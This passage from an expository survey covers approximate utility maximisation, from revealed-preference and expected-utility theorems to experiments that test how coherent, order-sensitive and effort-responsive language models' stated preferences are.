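u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y) for every option y on the menu.

The threshold δ(y) can differ between options. Without further restrictions, any choices would fit, because all the options could have the same utility. Dziewulski therefore has the researcher specify in advance which options are clearly better than which others, and requires that nobody choose an option when a clearly better one is available.

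A person strictly reveals a preference for x over y if she chooses x from a menu that contains something clearly better than y. Dziewulski proves that, under mild technical conditions, some u and δ fit her choices if and only if these strict preferences never form a cycle.

For example, suppose a large drink is clearly better than a small drink of the same kind. Someone chooses a small coffee over a large tea, and on another day a small tea over a large coffee. Her first choice reveals that she strictly prefers a small coffee to a small tea, because she turned down a large tea, which is clearly better than a small one. Her second choice reveals the opposite. No threshold can explain both choices, because one high enough to make her overlook the difference in each case would also make her overlook the difference between a large and a small drink of the same kind.

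To prove this half of the theorem, suppose she chooses x when z is available, and z is clearly better than y. Because she chose x, u(x) is at least u(z) − δ(z). Because she would never choose y over z, u(z) − δ(z) is greater than u(y). So u(x) is greater than u(y), and there can be no cycle, because a cycle would require some option to have a higher utility than itself.

The drinker's choices could still come from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking any option that is good enough. Her standard might have been lower on the second day, so that a small tea was good enough even though a large coffee was available. In ordinary shopping data, satisficing is usually impossible to distinguish from maximisation, because a shopper who can afford a large bundle can also afford every smaller one.

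Afriat's index can also be expressed as a threshold. Suppose one bundle is clearly better than another only if it contains at least λ times as much of everything. Our shopper bought (3, 2) for £8 when (2, 3) cost £7. A bundle λ times as large as (2, 3) would have cost £7λ, which she could have afforded only if λ was at most 8/7. If λ is any larger, her purchases reveal no strict preferences and the cycle disappears. Her threshold is therefore 8/7, so she behaves like someone who can fail to notice when a bundle is almost a seventh larger. Dziewulski proves that the threshold is always the reciprocal of the efficiency index.

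A change of taste would produce the same receipts, so this does not mean that she really has trouble noticing. But there is some evidence that people fail to follow preferences they hold. Dziewulski cites a 2020 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which 90% of participants said they wanted to follow the rule of never choosing a gamble that another one plainly beats. Of these, 85% went on to break it at least once.

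Dziewulski's theorem doesn't show that such a person is an ε-maximiser for any particular ε, because the thresholds vary and the unit of utility is arbitrary. A fixed threshold is a stricter requirement. *Eliciting the just-noticeable difference* gives a condition for deciding whether a set of purchases could come from someone whose preferences form a semiorder.

### Predicting an agent with a threshold

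In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume a threshold rather than inferring one from past choices, and ask what they can then predict about an AI system's choices in a new situation.

They assume the system maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we have observed it. Many models would fit those observations, and they can imply different choices elsewhere. We can only be sure that an exact maximiser will avoid a decision if some particular alternative is better under every model that fits. If the system can overlook differences of up to λ, the alternative must be better by more than λ under every such model.

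Suppose a medical system chooses between treatments A and B, and its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. In the past, a share q of patients had normal blood pressure. Among them, a share a recovered with treatment A and a share b with treatment B. The system now has to treat patients who are taking a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. For the share 1 − q who would otherwise have had abnormal blood pressure, its past behaviour doesn't reveal what it expects. At worst, it expects all of them to recover with B and none with A. The least advantage that A can have in its eyes is therefore

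q(a − b) − (1 − q).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, this is 0.17 if q = 0.9 and 0.04 if q = 0.8. An exact maximiser will choose A in both cases. If λ is 0.1, we can still rule out B when q = 0.9, but not when q = 0.8.

In Bellot and colleagues' example, q is only 0.4, a is 1 and b is 0.5. The least advantage is then −0.4, so we can't predict even an exact maximiser's choice. When they also let the system's probabilities for the original environment differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the least advantage falls to −0.55. Small errors in belief and small differences that the system overlooks both make its choices harder to predict, even if they rarely change them.

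### Perfect scores for fragile agents

All the measures of past choices in this section infer a perturbation from contradictions instead of applying one and observing the result. An agent can therefore score perfectly because nothing in the test disturbed it. For example, a trader who misreads any price shown in red can have an efficiency index of 1 and an e of 0 if every price in the experiment is in black.

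Both measures can miss a flip even when it happens, by treating it as indifference. Suppose heads tickets cost £2, tails tickets cost £1, and a buyer with £8 chooses (2, 4) when the screen is blue and (1, 6) when it is grey. Both purchases cost £8, so neither reveals a strict preference, and her efficiency index is 1. Her e is 0, because both purchases maximise expected utility if each pound of winnings up to £3 adds 2 to her utility and each further pound adds 1. But if her utility is the logarithm of her winnings, (2, 4) is the best purchase and is worth as much to her as £2.83 for certain, while (1, 6) is worth only £2.45.

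A perfect score may also mean that the test was too easy. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income changes, she can't contradict herself as long as she spends all her money. To allow for this, researchers often compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets. De Clippel and Rozen did so with the Dutch data and found much more consistency than random choice would produce.

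We can use these measures to test robustness by changing something irrelevant, varying the prices as well, and calculating one score for all the purchases together. Suppose the shop had blue signs when our first shopper bought (3, 2) and grey signs when she bought (2, 3). Each purchase alone has an efficiency index of 1, but together they have an index of 7/8. To find out whether the change of signs lowered the index, we would also need her score for the same budgets with blue signs throughout, since she might have contradicted herself even if the signs had stayed blue.

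## From nearly satisfied axioms to a nearly correct utility function

An agent who violates the independence axiom even slightly is not an expected utility maximiser, but she may be close to one. Mathematicians use the phrase "almost implies near" for theorems showing that anything that almost satisfies a condition is near something that satisfies it exactly. Two such theorems apply to preferences over lotteries. They use the size of a violation to bound how far the agent's utility function can be from an expected utility function.

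### The size of an Allais violation

In the Allais paradox, many people prefer A, $2,400 for certain, to B, a 33% chance of $2,500 with a 66% chance of $2,400. Yet they prefer D, a 33% chance of $2,500, to C, a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function on money fits both choices. To measure how serious this violation is, we can find, for each lottery, the chance of $2,500 that a person considers equally good.

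Suppose a woman is indifferent between $2,400 for certain and a 98% chance of $2,500. If she satisfied the axioms, we could replace $2,400 with that chance wherever it appears. B would then be worth a 0.33 + 0.66 × 0.98 = 97.68% chance of $2,500, less than A's 98%, so she is right to take A. C would be worth a 0.34 × 0.98 = 33.32% chance of $2,500, more than D's 33%, so she should take C.

She takes D, but a small adjustment explains why. If she treats the 34% in C as 33%, C is worth only 32.34% to her and D is better. An adjustment of 0.02 would make D better even for someone who liked $2,400 as much as $2,500, because C would then be worth 32%. By her valuation of $2,400, choosing D gives up a 0.32% chance of $2,500, or $8 on average.

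### Two relaxed axioms

The theorems assume that preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous. There are n prizes, and a "ticket" gives the best prize with some probability and the worst prize otherwise. If the agent always prefers tickets with a higher probability of the best prize, she is indifferent between each lottery p and exactly one ticket. Let u(p) be that ticket's probability of the best prize. The function u represents her preferences and runs from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best.

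The first relaxed axiom is *ε-reduction of compound lotteries*. Mix a lottery p, with probability λ, and a lottery q, with probability 1 − λ. The value of the mixture must be close to the average of the two values:

|u(λp + (1 − λ)q) − λu(p) − (1 − λ)u(q)| < ε.

The second is *ε-independence*. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, then for every lottery r and probability α there must be a probability α′, with |α − α′| < ε, such that she is indifferent between

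αp + (1 − α)r and α′q + (1 − α′)r.

When we replace part of a lottery with something equally good, we may have to adjust the mixing probability, but by less than ε. In the Allais example, p is $2,400, q is the 98% chance of $2,500, r is nothing, and the mixing probability falls from 0.34 to 0.33.

### The two theorems

Let ℓ(p) be the average of u over the prizes in p, weighted by their probabilities. This is the expected utility function that agrees with u about every prize received for certain. The theorems limit the distance between u and ℓ:

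- Under ε-reduction, |u(p) − ℓ(p)| is less than (k − 1)ε, where k is the number of prizes that p can yield, if k is at least 2. It is therefore less than (n − 1)ε for every lottery.
- Under ε-independence, |u(p) − ℓ(p)| is less than n²ε.

With three prizes and ε = 0.02, the bounds are 0.04 and 0.18.

The first bound can be proved for three prizes by applying the axiom twice. A lottery over three prizes is a mixture of one prize and a lottery over the other two, so by the axiom its value is within ε of the average of the values of those two parts. The two-prize lottery is also a mixture, which adds another error of at most ε. Each further prize adds one more step, with another error of at most ε.

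We can get a tighter bound because u and ℓ agree exactly about tickets. With three prizes, every lottery is a mixture of the middle prize and a ticket, so there is only one step and the bound is ε, or 0.02. With more prizes, we can split the lottery into two halves, then split each half again, and so on. The average of the errors in the two halves is no more than the larger error, so each round adds at most ε. For 1,000 prizes, ten rounds are enough.

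We can also tighten the second bound. Replace each prize, except the best and the worst, with an equally good ticket. Each replacement shifts less than ε of the total probability, so it changes the final chance of the best prize by less than ε. After n − 2 replacements, the total error is less than (n − 2)ε. With ε = 0.02, the bounds compare as follows:

| Prizes | ε-reduction, (n − 1)ε | ε-reduction, by halves | ε-independence, n²ε | ε-independence, (n − 2)ε |
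|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 19.98 | 0.20 | 20,000 | 19.96 |

Both functions lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is useless. An agent that satisfies ε-reduction stays fairly close to expected utility even with a thousand prizes, while ε-independence gives no useful bound for that many prizes unless ε is far smaller.

The second axiom also allows no tolerance when r is the same lottery as q. In that case α′q + (1 − α′)r is just q, whatever α′ is, so an agent that is indifferent between p and q must also be indifferent between q and every mixture of p and q. Suppose the woman in the Allais example dislikes complicated gambles and values a coin toss between $2,400 and the 98% chance of $2,500 only as much as a 97% chance of $2,500. This is compatible with ε-reduction at ε = 0.02, but it violates ε-independence for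 every ε.

So an agent can be very close to maximising expected utility and still fail the second axiom, but it will satisfy the first. If u is within δ of ℓ everywhere, the value of a mixture and the average value of its parts are both within δ of the mixture's expected utility. They therefore differ by at most 2δ, and ε-reduction holds for any ε above 2δ.

### Losses and units

If u and ℓ differ by at most δ, choosing by ℓ loses at most 2δ of u, by the same reasoning as for an agent that misjudges each option by at most δ. Likewise, an agent that chooses by u is a 2δ-maximiser of ℓ. With three prizes and ε = 0.02, the tighter bounds limit the agent's loss on any choice to 0.04, which is equivalent to replacing a 4% chance of the best prize with a 4% chance of the worst.

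The distance between u and ℓ is meaningful only if both are on the same fixed scale. Otherwise, dividing both by 1,000 would make them a thousand times closer without changing any choice. Assigning 0 to the worst prize and 1 to the best is not enough to fix the scale. If ℓ represents the preferences of an exact expected utility maximiser, so does ℓ², which has the same endpoints but differs from ℓ by 0.25 for a lottery where ℓ = 0.5. We therefore define u of a lottery as the probability p for which the agent is indifferent between that lottery and a chance p of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise.

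That scale depends on which prizes we include. Suppose a traveller would accept a risk of a fatal crash of at most 1 in 10,000 to go to Cardiff instead of Amsterdam. If the crash is the worst prize and Cardiff the best, then Amsterdam is worth 0.9999. An error of 0.02 is 200 times the difference between the two cities, so almost any choice she makes between lotteries over cities is consistent with the theorems. If the crash were not among the prizes, the same ε would limit her choices much more.

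A related theorem about groups depends on units in the same way. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) considers a planner who chooses for several people, where she and they are all exact expected utility maximisers. Suppose that whenever everyone likes x at least as much as y, the planner's utility for x is at most ε below her utility for y. Then her utility function is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of theirs. This bound doesn't grow with the number of people or options. Rescaling the individuals' utilities makes no difference, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate, but multiplying the planner's utility by ten makes her violations ten times as large.

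### Violations that grow with the stakes

Similar theorems apply when an agent has to form its own probabilities. Suppose a woman buys some tickets that pay £1 if a coin lands heads and others that pay £1 if it lands tails. She values each bundle x of tickets at u(x) pounds, which means she finds the bundle exactly as good as receiving that amount for certain. Suppose also that, for any two bundles, she values the bundle halfway between them within £ε of the average of their values.

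If one of the two bundles is empty and the other is 2x, the bundle halfway between them is x, so u(x) is within ε of u(2x)/2. By the same reasoning, u(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of u(4x)/4, and so on. The errors add up to at most ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + … = 2ε. As n grows, u(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ approaches the expected payout of x for some fixed probability of heads. Her valuation is therefore within £2ε of this expected payout, even for bundles worth millions.

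The conclusion is strong because the condition is demanding. A cautious buyer might value every bundle at its worst payout. To her, ten heads tickets are worth nothing and so are ten tails tickets, but five of each are worth £5, so she violates the condition by £5. With a thousand tickets instead of ten, she violates it by £500. She therefore doesn't satisfy the condition for any fixed ε, and her valuations aren't close to any expected payout.

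The same distinction applies to consistency over time, the other half of Panickssery's criterion. Let d(t) be the weight an agent gives to money after a delay t. Exponential discounting, in which d(t) = γ^t, requires d(s + t) = d(s)d(t). If the two sides of this equation always agree to within a factor of 1 + ε, then for some γ, d(t) is within the same factor of γ^t at every delay. For example, someone who discounts exponentially but takes an extra 5% off anything that isn't immediate has an error factor of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05, however long the delays. But with d(t) = 1/(1 + t), a common model of impatience, the factor is 5.8 when both delays are 10 and grows without limit as the delays get longer.

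### Agents whose choices vary

All these theorems assume that the agent has one fixed ranking. An agent that chooses Cardiff on Monday and Bangkok on Tuesday from the same offer has no u to compare with ℓ, unless it is indifferent between them. The theorems therefore exclude agents whose choices flip erratically, although people in repeated experiments contradicted themselves in about a fifth of pairs of answers. The theorems also exclude Luce's coffee drinker, whose indifference between neighbouring cups is not transitive.

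Noise also makes it hard to measure ε. Many people choose a safe prize over a riskier, larger one, but choose the riskier one after the experimenter divides both chances of winning by four. Economists call this the common ratio effect and have long treated it as a violation of independence. But dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in value between the two options by four. Suppose people really prefer the safe prize in both cases, and the noise in each choice has a standard deviation equal to the original difference in value. They choose the safe prize 84% of the time with the original chances and 60% of the time with the reduced ones. If the errors are independent, 34% of people switch from safe to risky and only about 10% switch the other way, although everyone's preferences satisfy independence exactly.

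McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, argue that earlier observations of the common ratio effect tell us little about preferences unless we make strong assumptions about noise. They had 900 people value prizes instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio preference. Experiments that used a different method to separate preferences from noise did find such preferences in individuals, so the question remains open. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) study how to test for the effect when choices are random, including when people's utility functions vary from one choice to the next.

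A theorem for noisy agents would have to start from choice probabilities instead of a ranking. The closest existing result concerns random utility models, in which an agent draws a ranking at random before each choice and follows it. The economists Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found the condition that such an agent must satisfy. For any list of choices from menus, the probabilities that the agent makes each choice can't add up to more than the largest number of choices on the list that are consistent with a single ranking.

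Suppose a traveller picks Cardiff over Bangkok, Bangkok over Amsterdam and Amsterdam over Cardiff, each with probability 0.7. A random utility model draws a ranking at random, and any one ranking can produce at most two of these choices, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so no random utility model fits.

Nascimento (2022), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, relaxes the condition. For a list without repetitions, the total may exceed McFadden and Richter's limit by up to ε/2. Lists with repetitions get a proportionally larger allowance. He proves that an agent meets the relaxed condition exactly when some random utility model matches its choice probabilities with a total error of at most ε across all options and menus. The traveller's total of 2.1 is within 2 + ε/2 only if ε is at least 0.2. If she picks each city a third of the time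 when all three are on offer, 0.2 is also enough. A model with three equally likely rankings then gives each of her cyclic choices a probability of 2/3, so it is off by 1/30 on each of six probabilities, for a total error of 0.2.

Nascimento derives this from a more general result about how much money others can extract from an agent. Suppose an agent will buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 on heads for 52p, and one that pays £1 on tails for 51p. A bookmaker who sells her both makes a certain profit of 3p, and her prices differ from a consistent pair, such as 50p and 50p, by a total of 3p. In general, if nobody can make a certain profit of more than ε from her by trading at most one of each ticket, her prices are within a total of ε of consistent probabilities.

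In practice, we have to estimate choice probabilities from a limited number of choices. In *Measurement Error Random Utility Model*, Rehbeck (2026) announced a relaxed version of McFadden and Richter's condition, developed with three co-authors, that allows for errors in these estimates. The relaxed condition depends on whether each error limits the true probability from above or from below.

However, an agent can fit a random utility model closely without coming close to maximising any one utility function. An agent that chooses uniformly at random fits such a model perfectly, because the model allows all rankings to be equally likely. These models also don't require the rankings to satisfy independence.

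To extend the two theorems to noisy agents, we would therefore also have to limit the noise. We could define u(p) by the ticket that the agent chooses over p exactly half the time, and check the relaxed axioms on those values. If u is within δ of ℓ, and noise shifts the agent's valuation of each option by at most s on any occasion, she never misjudges an option by more than δ + s, so the option she chooses is at most 2(δ + s) worse than the best one, as measured by ℓ. With δ = 0.02 and s = 0.03, she loses at most 0.10. Her choice between options of similar value may change from one occasion to the next, but she still approximately maximises a single expected utility function.

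## Language models' preferences under small changes

To find out how close a noisy agent comes to maximising one utility function, we need to know how often it makes each choice. This is easier to measure in language models than in people, because an experimenter can ask a model the same question thousands of times without boredom or memory of earlier answers affecting the results.

### From forced choices to utilities

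In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome x is normally distributed with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), independently of the others. The probability of choosing x over y is then

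Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(0.5), or about 69%. The experimenters use a computer to find the means and variances that best fit the recorded choices, then check the result on choices they left out of the fit.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the more capable ones had more coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately, and the value they placed on a lottery was closer to its expected utility. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were a coin toss.

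This is good evidence of a rough overall ranking, but weaker evidence about choices between outcomes the model ranks closely. A model that strongly prefers a kayak to an asteroid impact will rarely produce a cycle containing both, however erratically it chooses between a kayak and a parrot. Averaging over the two orders can also hide flips. If a model always answers "A", swapping the options reverses every choice, but the average is 50% for each outcome, which looks like indifference.

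Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar under superficial changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and put long software engineering logs before the questions. The utilities from the different versions were strongly correlated.

Utilities can be strongly correlated across versions of the questions even when many preferences flip. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and each version adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every utility. The utilities from two versions will have a correlation of about 0.92, but the two versions will disagree 48% of the time on the order of two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.1.

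### Changes that leave the options alone

Experimenters have changed questions in many ways, but only some of these changes are irrelevant perturbations, which leave the options' values the same or nearly the same.

| Change to the question | Effect on the options | When a consistent chooser may switch |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order or rename the labels | None | When the options are tied or nearly tied |
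| Translate or rephrase | None, if the meaning survives | When the options are tied or nearly tied |
| Ask for reasoning first | None, but the model computes more | When the reasoning corrects a mistake |
| Add a "no preference" answer | Adds an option | When it likes the new answer at least as much |
| Improve one option | Raises its value | Only towards the improved option |
| Add a deadline | May make an option worthless | When the deadline rules out its earlier choice |

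The order of options can determine a model's choice when nothing else distinguishes them. In an experiment described in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models chose among four meaningless identifiers presented in varying orders. Grok 3 picked whichever was listed first in all 50 requests. This made its choices no worse, because no identifier was better than another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to test label invariance. If A and B are labels for the same investment portfolio, a model without a label or position bias should give each answer a probability of one half.

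Order matters much less when a model has a clear view. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a check in which models answered each question 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times in the other. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same, and being listed first raised an option's share by only about 2 percentage points. But the bias depended on how the experimenters asked. In follow-up questions, GPT-5 mini favoured the first-listed option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, and the last-listed one by 12.9 points in a forced choice. We therefore can't measure a model's order bias once and subtract it from every result.

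*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 dilemmas in two languages. Translation moved the choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and flipped between two and six preferences, but the relative positions of the models the paper compared stayed the same.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. When the models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain themselves before rating caused some of the largest changes.

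Khan and colleagues also made a relevant change to the available answers. Mazeika and colleagues had calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, and again got unequal values. They then added a fifth answer, "No preference", and GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

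Adding an answer can legitimately change what an agent chooses. "No preference" would be sensible if the lives were nearly tied in value, but not for an agent that would give up ten lives for one. If "No preference" means leaving the decision to chance, an expected utility maximiser that prefers one side would never choose it, because a coin toss is worse than getting the preferred option for certain. Either the exchange rate comes from forcing GPT-4o to choose, or GPT-4o has a preference that it doesn't report when it can give a neutral answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the exchange rate doesn't predict GPT-4o's answers in a slightly different format.

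### Cycles that order and wording don't explain

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare every pair of 50 items, using four wordings of the question, both orders of each pair and random labels. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people or which isotope had the longer half-life.

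If every item has a fixed score, and each choice adds noise from the same distribution to both scores, the choices must satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*: if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. Every model violated this condition on every task by more than chance would explain, even among questions with the same wording and order.

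This result doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because the noise in that model can differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −1, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The agent almost always chooses A over B, but chooses A over C only 58% of the time, because C's utility varies so much. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the means form a single ranking.

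One of Chawla and colleagues' examples is harder to explain this way. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Majority choices can't form a cycle like this in a Thurstonian model, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a language model has several internally consistent rankings and picks one at random for each choice. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new choices better than a model with one. Gemma 4 31B's choices required one ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

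Some of the extra rankings may be patterns of error rather than competing values. The cities have only one correct ranking by population, but describing the answers that four of the seven models gave about it took the equivalent of two or more rankings.

### Improving one option step by step

Some changes should affect choices in a known direction. If you prefer a house to a car, you should still prefer the house after somebody repairs its roof. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used this idea to test whether the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues reported extends to new versions of the same outcomes.

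Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each of 100 of the original outcomes. Each outcome and its six versions formed a seven-rung ladder that varied the quality or severity of one feature rather than an amount such as a sum of money. Each model compared every rung with the same 30 other statements, ten times in each order, which took about 420,000 queries per model.

For each ladder and comparison statement, the seven win rates p₁ to p₇ record how often the model chose each rung over the statement. The main test requires

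p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

so a better version must never win less often than a worse one. Each model produced 3,000 of these curves. On average across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the curves passed. These are the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4:

| Model | Reasoning | Curves with no dip | Equivalent dip rate per step | Fit of a steadily rising or falling curve (R²) | Curves with a significant rise |
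|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | Off | 25.3% | 20% | 0.853 | 86.1% |
| Nano | On | 58.2% | 9% | 0.928 | 76.8% |
| Mini | Off | 54.1% | 10% | 0.932 | 82.3% |
| Mini | On | 74.3% | 5% | 0.962 | 70.0% |
| Standard | Off | 41.3% | 14% | 0.880 | 77.2% |
| Standard | On | 58.6% | 9% | 0.914 | 66.3% |

The fourth column gives the chance of a dip at each of the six steps, calculated from the pass rate by assuming dips are independent. For example, if each step has a 5% chance of a dip, about 74% of curves will have none.

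Reasoning before answering raised the pass rate for all three sizes, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The pass rate also rose for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, but fell from 79.5% to 70.7% for GLM-4.5.

The mini version did better than the standard one with or without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time. Larger models therefore aren't always more coherent by this measure. This is consistent with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that utility functions fit larger models better, because a fitted utility function can predict most choices well and still miss many small dips.

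### How much a dip matters

A curve fails the strict test if it dips even slightly. Suppose the seven win rates are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90%. The curve fails because the fifth rung is lower than the fourth, a difference of one answer out of 20. Yet the closest curve that never falls fits these win rates with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Random noise alone could cause many such failures if the answers were independent. A model that tossed a coin on two neighbouring rungs and was perfectly consistent on all the others would fail 44% of the time. If it chose the lower rung with probability 45% and the higher with probability 55%, it would still fail about 21% of the time.

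But the answers in this experiment weren't independent. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so a model normally gives its most probable answer. Ten repetitions in the same order will mostly produce the same answer, so many dips must be responses to the wording of the rungs.

Ajayi and colleagues note that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, and conclude that the models' choices are decisive but inconsistent. However, at temperature 0 a model can give the same answer every time even if it assigns that answer a probability of only 51%, so a win rate of 100% doesn't show a strong preference.

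A dip implies a minimum loss, which depends on the difference in value between the rungs. Suppose the fifth rung is better than the fourth by g, and a model chooses the fourth rung over statement B but B over the fifth rung. If B's value lies between those of the two rungs, the first choice loses the difference between B and the fourth rung, the second loses the difference between the fifth rung and B, and these losses add up to g. If B is better or worse than both rungs, one of the choices alone loses more than g. So at least one choice loses g/2 or more. The pass rate treats all dips alike, although a dip between two almost identical rungs may be as harmless as any other flip near a tie, while a model that accepts the second rung and rejects the sixth has made a serious mistake.

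Three less strict measures show that the models did respond to the quality of the rungs. The R² of the best-fitting rising or falling curve averaged 0.932. A trend test found a significant rise in 77.2% of curves, though it counts near-identical repetitions as separate evidence, which makes the results look more significant than they are. Ajayi and colleagues also used the rung number and the comparison statement to predict answers they had held back. Their predictions ranked an answer that favoured the ladder above one that didn't 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the rung numbers.

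In an appendix, Ajayi and colleagues define two measures that would help separate noise from real reversals, including one that counts only statistically significant dips, but they don't report results for either. The best evidence that the dips reflect real inconsistency comes from direct comparisons. When standard GPT-5.4 without reasoning had to choose between two rungs of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99.0% of the time, yet more than half of its curves had dips.

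The strict test can also be too lenient. A model that always answers "A" has a win rate of exactly 50% on every rung, so it passes every time. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of significant rises, 58.0%, and its average curve was notably flat. Flat curves are correct if the comparison statement is far better or far worse than the whole ladder, but a model that ignored the changes would also produce them. Reasoning made significant rises less common for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, so it may improve results on the strict test partly by flattening the curves.

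Some of the ladders may also be faulty. Ajayi and colleagues started with 146 and had GPT-5.5 check them in three ways. It ranked the seven rungs of every surviving ladder in the intended order. But when it checked whether each step changed only the intended feature, 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. If a step also changes something else that affects a model's preferences, a dip may be reasonable.

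The researchers suggest that models are least coherent on topics where their training texts disagree. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for the four ladders about life and species and 43% for the one ladder about religion. With so few ladders, the pattern may not hold for other statements on the same topics.

### Choosing under a deadline

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models questions where a deadline settles which option is better. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, between $100,000 and $500,000, in ten years. In some of the 960 prompts, only results within one to five years counted, so the larger sum would arrive too late.

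The researchers studied Qwen3-4B, a small model, most closely. Without a deadline, its preference between the two sums was stable when their order changed. With a deadline of one to five years, it chose the useless later payment 47–53% of the time. This near-even split came from the positions of the two sums on the page, not from near-indifference between them. Changing the labels or the size of the later payment made almost no difference.

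If we averaged Qwen3-4B's answers over both orders, it would look indifferent between $20,000 and nothing. Its stability without a deadline did not indicate whether it could choose sensibly with one. Of the 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly 95–100% of the time. These included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, though the smaller Claude models relied on a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons.

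### Preferred outcomes and better work

A model may answer questions about its preferences consistently without those preferences affecting anything else it does. Mazeika and colleagues found some transfer to freely worded answers, though these were still answers about what the model would choose. When asked, for example, which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

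Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as saving animals of different species and adopting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing about the outcomes.

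| Comparison | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

These figures leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes. Preferred outcomes therefore had little or no effect on essay quality. Larger gaps in utility didn't increase the effect, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote.

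If effort costs a model nothing, it should do its best for any outcome that it likes better than nothing, and a better prize would make no difference. But the models weren't already doing their best, because telling them to make an effort improved their work. If effort has a cost c and raises the chance of winning by q, a maximiser should make the effort when

q × (value of the prize) > c.

Better prizes should then lead to better work at least sometimes. But the models did no better work in a competition even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when no prize was stated.

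A model might have the preferences but not act on them here. It may not believe that a sponsor will pay, or that extra effort would improve its chances. Training may also have taught it to give every user the same standard of work, whatever its preferences. The results for harmful outcomes show that the stakes had some effect on the models' behaviour, but the models may have been following trained rules about harm rather than their own rankings.

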